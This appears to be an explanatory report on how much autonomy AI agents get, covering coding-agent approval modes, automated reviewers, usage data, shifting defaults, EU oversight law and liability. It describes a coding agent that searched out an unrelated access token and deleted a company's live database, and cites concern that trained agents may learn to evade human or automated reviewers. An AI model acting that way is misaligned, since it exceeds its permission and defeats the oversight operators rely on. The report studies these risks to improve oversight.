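In these systems, people control the policy and an automated reviewer checks the actions. This can be safer than asking a person to approve everything, but a shop that uses such a system should not tell customers that a person checks each refund. The system provides fuller human oversight only if people also look for the reviewer's mistakes and correct the policy when they find them.

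Reading random approvals is a slow way to find those mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer misses 11% of them, about one approval in 9,000 is a mistake. A manager who read 100 approvals a day would see one about every three months, and might not recognise it. Planting false claims reveals mistakes much sooner, whether the reviewer is a person or an AI model, and with a model the manager can plant hundreds without the fatigue or suspicion they would cause in a person. The manager could also start with approvals that share a card, an address or a photograph.

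OpenAI (2026) combines several methods to oversee the agents its staff use. Administrators set limits that employees can't override, and Codex logs requests, approvals and blocked connections. When security software raises an alert, another AI agent examines the logs and passes its analysis to the security team. People make the final judgment, but again only on cases that software has flagged.

### Where people should still approve actions

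Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on. Its documentation says to use auto mode when the user trusts the general direction of the task, "not as a replacement for review on sensitive operations". In March, Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

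OpenAI's advice is less specific. It says higher-risk actions should stop for review, but its automated reviewer, Auto-review, can do that review. One exception is when Codex needs access to another application on the user's computer, which the user must still approve. For everything else, OpenAI says Auto-review should add to a good sandbox, monitoring and the company's own policy, not replace them.

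A company can use different arrangements for different types of action. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule sends a chosen type of action to a person even when auto mode handles the rest. The refund agent could work the same way at night, paying small refunds under automated review and putting refunds above $200 and changes of address in a queue for the clerk. If a third of the day's 40 large refunds arrive overnight, she will have about 13 to review in the morning, which will take about 40 minutes at three minutes each. The customer with the $400 coffee machine will have waited a few hours for his money.

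## Who sets the level and how it shifts in use

The refund agent's overnight settings can change. The vendor might release an update with a new default, the manager might add an exception for regular customers, or the clerk might click "don't ask again" on a busy afternoon. Each change would give the agent more autonomy, and the other two parties might not notice.

### Developer, deployer and user

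The two best-documented coding agents show how the three share control. The Codex column describes the product as of May 2026.

| Who | What they decide | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which modes exist, and which one a new session starts in | Six modes; most sessions start in auto mode | The agent works inside a sandbox and asks the user before crossing its boundary |
| Deployer | Which modes staff can use | Can set a default for everyone, and can switch off auto mode or the mode that bypasses checks | Can limit who or what approves requests, and can rewrite part of the automated reviewer's policy |
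| User | The mode for today's work | Can switch with a keystroke, or from some of the approval prompts | Can choose read-only work, automated review or full access |

When a Claude Code session starts in a terminal, the software looks for a mode in the start command, then in the settings files. If it finds none, it uses the developer's default, so the developer chooses the mode for anyone who hasn't expressed a preference.

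Anthropic restricts some ways of loosening the settings. A downloaded project can include its own settings file, but that file can't start a session in auto mode or with the checks bypassed. To bypass the checks, users must enable that mode when they start the session and, the first time, accept responsibility for what the agent does.

A developer can also change the level for users who haven't changed any settings. On 1 July 2026 Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that gave users 60 seconds to answer the agent's questions before it continued without them. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, called this a "misfeature" and complained that it was documented only afterwards. By the do-nothing test, users who had been in the loop for those questions were now on the loop at most. Later that month, according to the release notes *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*, the agent went back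 to waiting unless the user chose a time limit.

### What Anthropic measured in February 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest published study of how people use these settings. It combines records of whole sessions from only one product, Claude Code, with data from the public API, which other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models. The API data covers thousands of deployments, but Anthropic could analyse only single tool calls.

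| Measure | Lower figure for experience, date or difficulty | Higher figure for experience, date or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full auto-approval | About 20%, for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, at about 10 sessions | About 9%, for more experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes, in October 2025 | Over 45 minutes, in January 2026 |
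| API tool calls with some human involvement | 87%, on the simplest tasks | 67%, on the most complex tasks |

A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. "Longest" means the 99.9th percentile, so only one turn in 1,000 lasts longer. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, so the growth was in a small number of ambitious sessions. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

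Anthropic also had Claude rate 998,481 API tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaged the scores within each group of similar actions. A high autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be acting independently rather than following explicit instructions.

| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys inside ordinary-looking software | 6.0 | 8.0 |
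| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking that a system is still running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Most groups had low risk scores, but their autonomy varied widely. Few combined high risk with high autonomy, and Anthropic believes that many of the most alarming groups, such as the one in the first row, were security tests.

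In the study, about 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Almost half the calls were for software engineering, so these averages may not apply to the refund agent. Emails to customers alone make up 25% of that agent's actions, and Anthropic counts them as irreversible.

The human-involvement figures are upper bounds. When Anthropic checked Claude's ratings by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes saw involvement where there was none. However, a customer's staff may also review an agent's work where Anthropic can't see it, and that review is not counted in the figures. The study covers one company's models over a few months and gives more weight to agents that make more tool calls.

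A newer study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. It measures who makes the decisions, not who approves the actions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The agent took about eight actions per prompt when users kept most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when users left most of the planning to it.

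### Are experienced users monitoring or letting go?

The February study interprets its results as a change in how users oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which would explain why auto-approval and interruptions rise together. On this reading, experienced users still oversee the agent, but they are on the loop rather than in it. Anthropic uses the same argument against rules that would require a person to approve every action.

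Many experienced users may instead have stopped checking. A rising interruption rate doesn't rule this out, because people interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the study has no separate count of those.

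The interruption rate is also measured per turn, and turns can contain very different amounts of work. The later study found that a prompt from someone new to a task's subject set off about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. If the same were true of new and long-standing Claude Code users, new users' 5% rate would mean one interruption per 100 actions, and experienced users' 9% rate would mean one per 133. Experienced users would then be interrupting slightly less often per action. The action counts are based on experience with a task's subject rather than with Claude Code, so this calculation shows only that the rise could disappear if interruptions were measured per action.

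The averages also don't show that the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. Some experienced users may watch closely while others leave the agent unattended. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. The auto-approval data came from accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study was published had averaged about five a day.

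Data on users' settings from June 2026 give a more direct test. About half of active command-line users had a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic found that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules went far beyond the routine commands that a careful user might allow, such as running a project's tests. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command at all, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether those are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share of active users who had a rule with almost no limit was either about 48% or about 24%.

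25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues saw the same habits inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox. One settings file allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals.

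These figures are evidence against the monitoring interpretation for a large minority of users. Someone who wanted to monitor dangerous actions would have little reason to exempt nearly all commands from approval, because a command can do damage before they react. But bypassing the checks is reasonable in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of those sessions ran in one. A better test would compare how often experienced and new users stop actions that would have caused harm.

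### Autonomy that agents could use but don't

The February study argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. Part of the evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily, when they should have jumped with each new Anthropic model if capability were the only limit. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

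The study also cites METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while even the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The study warns against comparing these numbers directly. The first is how long a person would need and the second is how long the agent ran, so a fast agent might finish five hours of human work in 42 minutes.

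Even if the overhang is real, it only concerns what agents can accomplish, and an agent can finish a task while doing harm along the way. A 50% success rate would also be too low to justify letting a refund agent pay claims unsupervised. The overhang can be a reason to test a higher level of autonomy, but a deployer still needs its own data on harm before adopting one.

### How the default moved

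In 2026 Anthropic moved Claude Code's default from manual approval to automated review in several steps.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| March | Auto mode began as an optional preview for Team customers, and administrators could turn it off |
| 14 August | It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| By 28 September | It became the default on every plan, including Enterprise, for people working in a terminal or the VS Code editor |
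| Late October | Anthropic began making it the default in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 4 November | A setup assistant for new agents began giving their built-in tools an automated check by default |

The March terms come from Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed the August switch on the day it happened. At first Enterprise customers had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Anthropic later extended the default to them in version 2.1.283, released by 28 September, when Aleinikov (2026) described it in *Claude Code Modes Compared*. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in manual mode. For the other Claude apps, Anthropic said it would email Enterprise administrators before changing the default.

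Users who don't change their settings now get the automated reviewer, so by the do-nothing test the default moved from in the loop to out of the loop for most commands. The effect on safety depends on how someone worked before. The change removes a check for users who reviewed commands carefully and never open the settings, but adds one for users who bypassed every check. The new default may not reach the second group as easily, because Claude Code keeps a default that the user has set and asks at most once whether to change it. Users who type the bypass option into the start command also override the new default each time.

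Anthropic justified the change with tests of Claude Code and said the data apply specifically to that product. The October step extended the default to apps whose users may not be programmers and whose agents may send messages rather than edit files. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but error rates measured on coding commands may not hold in these apps.

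The new default may also reduce another kind of oversight, the agent's own stops to ask for clarification. The February study found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and called such stops an important form of oversight. According to Anthropic, auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. A refund agent with the same nudge might guess which of two orders a customer meant instead of asking.

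An agent running with no person present has less autonomy by default. As of November, when a script starts Claude Code without setting a mode, the software denies any action that needs approval unless the deployer has arranged another way to approve it.

OpenAI offers a similar range of modes but, as of May 2026, had kept a person as the default approver. Its documentation recommends Codex's usual sandbox, a setting called "Auto", for folders under version control, and read-only access for other folders. In Auto, a person answers the agent's requests, whereas in Anthropic's similarly named auto mode, a model does. In November, *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) still described the sandbox's limits as controlled by the user.

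### Why the level tends to rise

All three parties can gain from fewer interruptions. Users benefit immediately. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Any harm from a missed check is rare, comes later and may fall on somebody else.

Companies that deploy agents want more output. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies that adopted it submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). That figure doesn't measure the quality of the changes, and the most productive people may have been the most eager to switch. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's own account of three customers, describes human review as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. One of the three, the robotics company Nuro, runs research agents overnight and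 has people review the finished work in the morning. Another, Garner Health, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

Developers compete for these customers. In its August announcement, Anthropic compared auto mode's resistance to attack with Codex's and stopped charging subscribers for the automated reviewer. Longer unattended runs also make Anthropic's most capable models more useful to buyers. Competition can favour safety when customers compare attack-resistance results, but customers notice interruptions every day and may never see evidence of a missed attack.

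We have less evidence about how organisations limit agents' autonomy. Anthropic's announcements feature customers it chose as success stories. A 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, cited in the February study, found that agents in real use tended to be simple and supervised by people. That survey predates the new defaults, so a deployer's competitors may no longer work that way.

### How a deployer can detect drift

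Drift is a change in an agent's level of autonomy that nobody responsible for the agent decided to make. For example, the level has drifted if the approval threshold stays at $200 but the clerk's exceptions gradually come to cover half of all large refunds. If a manager raises the threshold after a trial, that isn't drift, because the manager decided to make the change.

The simplest protection is to set the default explicitly, even when it matches the vendor's. Anthropic left sessions unchanged where an administrator had already chosen a default. Deployers should also check the settings after each update. They can repeat Cihon and colleagues' code inspection to see whether the agent's program has changed.

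Detecting the rest requires logs, which may be off until someone turns them on. Codex's exported logs are off by default, according to OpenAI. Once on, they record the sandbox and approval policy at the start of each conversation, whether each action was approved, and whether the decision came from a user or from the configuration. The shop needs similar records for its refund agent:

- For each action, what the agent did, the amount, the mode in force, and whether a person, a rule, an automated reviewer or nobody approved it.
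- For each request to a person, how long it waited, how long the review took, and the answer.
- For each change to a setting, rule, tool or model, who made it, when, and what it replaced.
- For each interruption or reversal, the reason.

These logs will contain customers' details, so the shop should limit who can read them.

At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues track how often Codex asks to leave its sandbox, how many requests the automated reviewer approves and rejects, how often users override it, and which commands it flags most. The shop can calculate similar ratios every month. It should exclude record look-ups because they would hide changes in the actions that matter. The invented figures below show a drift over six months while the written policy stayed the same.

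| Measure | March | September | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large refunds that the clerk decides | 40 of 40 a day | 30 of 60 a day | The exempted customers are reliable |
| Share of those that she refuses | 5% | 1% | The agent proposes fewer bad refunds |
| Typical review time | 3 minutes | 40 seconds | A better screen shows her the evidence sooner |
| Large refunds that turn out to be wrong | 6 of 1,200 in the month | 23 of 1,800 in the month | Someone has started looking harder |

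Each row has an innocent explanation, but it would be odd if all four were true. Planting false claims can help test these explanations. If the clerk caught 25 of 50 planted claims in March and 12 of 50 in September, the fall is unlikely to be chance, and neither a better agent nor a better screen would explain it.

A deployer should decide in advance when it will lower the agent's level of autonomy, because by the time the figures look bad, people will have come to depend on the agent's speed. Reasonable triggers include a serious loss, a fall in the catch rate below the figure that justified the current level, and a period of missing logs. A new model or tool is also a reason to return to a lower level for a few weeks, since earlier results may no longer apply.

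The fix should depend on the cause. If exceptions have spread, the manager can delete them. If the clerk is catching less, sending her more requests will probably make her miss more, and the shop would do better to lower the agent's limit per payment or hold payments for a day. The manager can usually limit the change to one type of action.

After lowering the level, the shop should count how many people work around the new setting. Anthropic says the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

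## What laws and standards require of human oversight

The shop's manager can change the refund agent's level of autonomy whenever the shop's figures justify it, but the law limits the choice for some agents. A rule that requires a person to approve each action permits only human-in-the-loop. A rule that requires a person to be able to intervene also permits human-on-the-loop. A rule that requires only a result, such as a low rate of harm, could permit any level.

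The best-known rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. It covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, so a company first has to determine whether its system is in that class.

### Which agents are high-risk

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's general definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them.

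An agent can be high-risk either because it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose appears in Annex III. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Deciding refunds is not on the list, so the shop's agent is probably not high-risk. Agents that screen job applicants or judge whether a person can get credit are high-risk.

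Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement "has no effect" on whether an agent is classified as high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. A developer can claim an exemption if the agent does only a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for someone else's assessment. The developer can cite what people do around the agent as part of the evidence that its job is that limited. But the exemption never applies to an agent that profiles people.

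Under the guidelines, a developer also can't avoid the classification by splitting a hiring agent into several small linked agents and having each one judged separately. If a general-purpose agent is marketed as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of its purpose, even if the terms of service exclude them. A deployer that changes what an agent is for can take on the developer's duties. If the shop starts using its refund agent to judge which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, it may have to meet every requirement the Act places on a developer. The guidelines are a draft and aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

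Some duties apply even to the refund agent. Since August 2026, the Act's transparency rules have covered agents that interact with people. Developers and deployers must also take steps to support the AI literacy of staff who work with these systems, so the shop should at least teach its clerk how the agent tends to fail.

### When the oversight rules start

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the EU postponed it through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which set these dates:

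| High-risk system | When the oversight rules apply |
|---|---|
| A use listed in Annex III, such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| A regulated product, or a safety component of one | From 2 August 2028 |
| A system already on the market before its date | Only if its design changes significantly afterwards |
| A system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if it is an older system |

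The exception for older systems may not cover an agent for long, because developers often replace its model or add tools. It is unclear which of these changes would count as significant.

Companies that follow an official "harmonised" standard are presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard has appeared, on quality management. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* recommends that the remaining standards address agents explicitly, starting with human oversight. The Commission has not yet issued its guidelines on the oversight duties, so a company choosing a level of autonomy now must rely mainly on the wording of the law.

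### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Suppose the shop also buys an agent that screens job applications, which is a high-risk use. The table applies the European Commission's *Article 14* page to this agent. "Provider" is the Act's term for the developer.

| Paragraph | What it requires | The hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | The vendor builds a screen that shows how the agent treats each application |
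| 2 | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse | Someone can notice that the agent is rejecting older applicants |
| 3 | Oversight measures must match the risks, the level of autonomy and the context; the developer builds them in, specifies them for the deployer, or both | An agent that sends rejections itself needs stronger measures than one that only ranks applicants |
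| 4 | The developer must enable the overseers to do their job | The vendor explains the agent's limits and provides a way to stop it |
| 5 | Two people must confirm certain biometric identifications | Does not apply |

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities, which the developer must provide "as appropriate and proportionate". The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
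- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output, in any particular situation;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe stop.

The first four paragraphs of Article 14 require people who can intervene, but they do not require a person to approve each action, so a human-on-the-loop arrangement could comply. The word "effectively" suggests that oversight must achieve a result, but the article sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. Like the US weapons directive, it sets a general standard without fixing a level of autonomy.

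Requiring that a person be able to reverse an agent's output limits how much autonomy the agent can have, because a reversal may come too late. If the hiring agent emails rejections at once, a manager who spots a mistake the next day can apologise, but the applicant may already have taken another job. Holding each rejection for two days gives the manager time to overrule it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. An assistant who has 18 seconds for each application and can't overrule the agent lacks both the support and the authority that the article requires. Developers and deployers that break these rules face fines of up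 to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Paragraph 5 does require approval for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. It forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate checks matter because two people who each catch 60% of false matches will together catch 84% if their mistakes are independent, but still only 60% if the second just copies the first. EU or national law can waive the rule for police, migration, border and asylum work where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although these are some of the settings in which a false match could do the most harm.

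### Would an automated reviewer comply?

If the hiring agent runs overnight and a second AI model approves or blocks each rejection, the shop could argue that this complies. Paragraph 3 lets the developer build oversight measures into the system, and no paragraph that applies to hiring requires a person to approve each decision. Oversight is meant to reduce risk, and in Anthropic's experiment an automated reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. The shop could add that its staff still set the policy, see the blocked cases and can switch the agent off.

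The argument against treating an automated reviewer as human oversight starts with the words "natural persons" in the EU AI Act. Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee the system while it is in use, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign the job to people. If everyone has gone home for the night, nobody is overseeing the agent. A manager who sees only the blocked cases also can't notice a pattern among the approved ones. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) discusses the risk that an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, may learn to evade human oversight. Such an agent could also learn to get past an automated reviewer.

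Going by the wording, the case against the shop is stronger if the automated reviewer is the only check, since a model can be one of the oversight measures but not the overseer. The shop would have a much better case if the agent held its rejections until morning and a trained manager then looked at a sample of those the reviewer had approved, checked the overall pattern, and had time to reverse any of them. The manager would then be on the loop for each rejection, though effective oversight would still depend on what the manager noticed.

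No official guidance appears to settle the matter. The European Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14, but a national guideline can't settle what an EU law means.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In 2018 guidance, European data protection authorities explained that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A second model would not meet that test, and neither would a clerk who approves everything unread. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article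 22 allows solely automated decisions in some cases, such as when the person affected gives explicit consent, but that person can then ask for a human to intervene. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article, so deployers should check the current text.

### Singapore, the United States and other official texts

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework treats an agent's level of autonomy as one of the factors that affect risk. It advises companies to limit the agent's tools and access before deciding how people will supervise it. Companies should then set checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, especially a high-stakes or irreversible one.

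The framework lists payments among its examples of irreversible actions, but it lets each company choose its checkpoints and set limits based on the amount, so the shop's clerk would not have to approve every refund. It also warns about automation bias and recommends training overseers and regularly auditing whether their oversight works. Although the framework is voluntary, it is clearer than Article 14 about checking results.

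The US standards body NIST has not set a required level of oversight either. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), also voluntary, asks organisations to define, assess and document how people oversee their AI systems, and to be able to override or deactivate a system that isn't behaving as intended. In February 2026, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose early work covers how an agent proves its identity and what it may access. Those standards would help to control permissions and trace actions to an agent, but they would not determine when a person must approve an action.

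| Text | Must a person approve? | Must a person be able to intervene? | Does it require a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, paragraphs 1 to 4 | No | Yes | It sets an aim, but no measured standard |
| Article 14, paragraph 5 | Yes, two people | Yes | As above |
| Data protection law, Article 22 | Not always | Yes, often at the person's request after the decision | No |
| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | At checkpoints the company chooses | Yes | It recommends auditing whether oversight works |
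| NIST's framework (voluntary) | No | Yes | It asks organisations to assess their oversight |

Some EU rules also tie a developer's duties to its model's autonomy. According to the European Commission, a general-purpose model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it counts as a model "with systemic risk". If it does, its developer must assess and manage risks, including those from the model's use in agents. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (November 2026), the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers recommended stronger testing and human oversight for highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse deployments. The recommendation is not legally binding, but it supports sorting actions by how easily someone can undo them.

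China's cyberspace regulator had issued rules for intelligent agents by June 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026). Companies that deploy agents in China should also check these rules.

### Who answers for what an agent does

A company can follow every oversight rule and still have to pay for what its agent does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The case involved a chatbot and one small claim, but a shop whose agent promises a $400 refund should expect a similar ruling.

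Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from defending themselves in court by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product-liability rules. It would also make deployers liable in some cases, such as when they substantially modify a system.

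In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive covers injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help the shop recover a wrong refund from its vendor. The shop would have to rely mainly on its contract with the vendor.

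None of these rules excuses a deployer on the grounds that no person was in the loop. Adding a person may not protect the deployer from outside claims either, but it gives the company someone to blame internally.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the system and the company behind it.

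One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly in control, failed to recover from a stall. Much of the public account focused on the pilots' errors. Elish doesn't deny these errors, but argues that automation had also left the pilots with less practice and a confusing situation to take over.

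The refund clerk is in a similar position if she has only 18 seconds per claim. Passi and Singh find the same pattern in how companies present agents. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent asks before consequential actions and users can interrupt it. This puts the responsibility on the user, who may not be able to tell when to interrupt.

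Assigning duties to developers and deployers means that they, rather than the overseer, have to explain the failure. If the hiring agent's overseer misses a discriminatory pattern, a regulator can ask whether the vendor made the pattern visible and whether the shop gave her enough training, time and authority. The Act's fines for breaking those duties apply to the companies, not to her. Passi and Singh would also have deployers secure access to incident records, arrange independent reviews, and set clear procedures for reporting failures. Those records could show that she lacked the information she needed.

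Article 26 does not stop an employer from disciplining an overseer, and a job title such as "AI oversight officer" may make her easier to blame. The Act's deployer duties also leave out people who use an agent privately. They have no employer to give them training or time. The refund clerk can't rely on Article 26 either, because the clerk's agent isn't high-risk.

### Can oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable?

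Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and identified two problems. People often can't perform the oversight the policies require, as the low catch rates for approval prompts also suggest. And the policies give governments a reason to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because the promise of a human check makes the algorithms seem safe. For example, an agency that couldn't defend letting an algorithm cut welfare benefits unsupervised might be able to introduce the same algorithm with a caseworker reviewing its decisions, even if she almost never overrules it.

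Green wants institutions to bear the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the decision. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticizes Article 14 for relying on human oversight without evidence that it reduces risk.

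The Act partly addresses this criticism by making human oversight, under Article 14, one requirement among several, alongside rules on risk management, data quality, accuracy and security. Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a developer has met the other requirements. On this reading, a developer can't use a human overseer to make up for a badly designed hiring agent. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, but argues that institutions can be designed to guard against this, as democracies do with officials. For example, they can require overseers to give reasons, make some decisions jointly and face review by others.

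These replies weaken the case for abandoning oversight rules, but they don't provide the evidence Green asks for. A deployer can gather some of it before choosing a level of autonomy by planting wrongly rejected applications among those the hiring agent's overseer reviews. If she misses most of them, the shop should not cite her review as a reason to trust the agent.

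## Working out from an incident whether autonomy was the cause

After an AI agent has done real damage, a useful verdict names a change that would have prevented the harm and whose drawbacks would have been worth accepting. People tend to conclude instead that the agent had too much autonomy or that it had the wrong permissions. Both are almost always true in a trivial sense, because there would have been no incident if a person had stopped the agent, and an agent can't do harm without access to something.

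### Five facts and one question

Suppose the shop's manager comes in on Monday and finds that the agent has refunded 300 customers $40 each for coffee grinders that work. The agent misread a supplier's notice and marked the grinder as faulty. The manager needs five facts before changing anything.

| What to establish | Where to look | What the manager finds |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal oversight | The settings and policy in force that night | Payments wait until 9 a.m. so that a manager can cancel them |
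| Effective oversight | Logs of who looked, and when | The manager on duty was ill, and nobody looked |
| Permissions | Everything the agent could reach, including access it found for itself | It could mark any product as faulty |
| What someone could undo | Backups and delays, and whether they worked | All 300 payments before 9 a.m., few of them afterwards |
| Time to intervene | From the first visible sign to the completed harm | Seven hours |

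The person nominally on the loop was in practice out of it. The manager can ask which single change would have prevented the loss. A stand-in could have cancelled all 300 payments if they had noticed the pattern. A clerk asked to approve the stock change could have refused it if she had read the supplier's notice. A limit of 20 automatic refunds per product per night would have held the loss to $800 even if nobody was paying attention.

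Changes that don't depend on a person's attention are somewhat better than adding a reviewer, because a reviewer who did no better than Anthropic's testers would let most repeats of the mistake through.

Most failures have several causes, which different people can fix. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on accident investigation in aviation and sorts the causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer trained and built the agent. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly; the term describes behaviour and does not imply a humanlike mind. The grinder refunds could involve all three: software that lets one record trigger hundreds of payments, an ambiguous notice, and a misreading of that notice.

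To tell these apart, an investigator needs the agent's inputs, outputs and written reasoning, the exact versions of the model and software, and the state of each tool before and after. Those records may not last. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and had agreements with some customers to keep none. A shop that discovers a problem after six weeks may have only its own copy of the records.

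### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is a first-hand account by the founder, Jer Crane. The agent, running in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate set-up for testing. It hit a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do that, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's team had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

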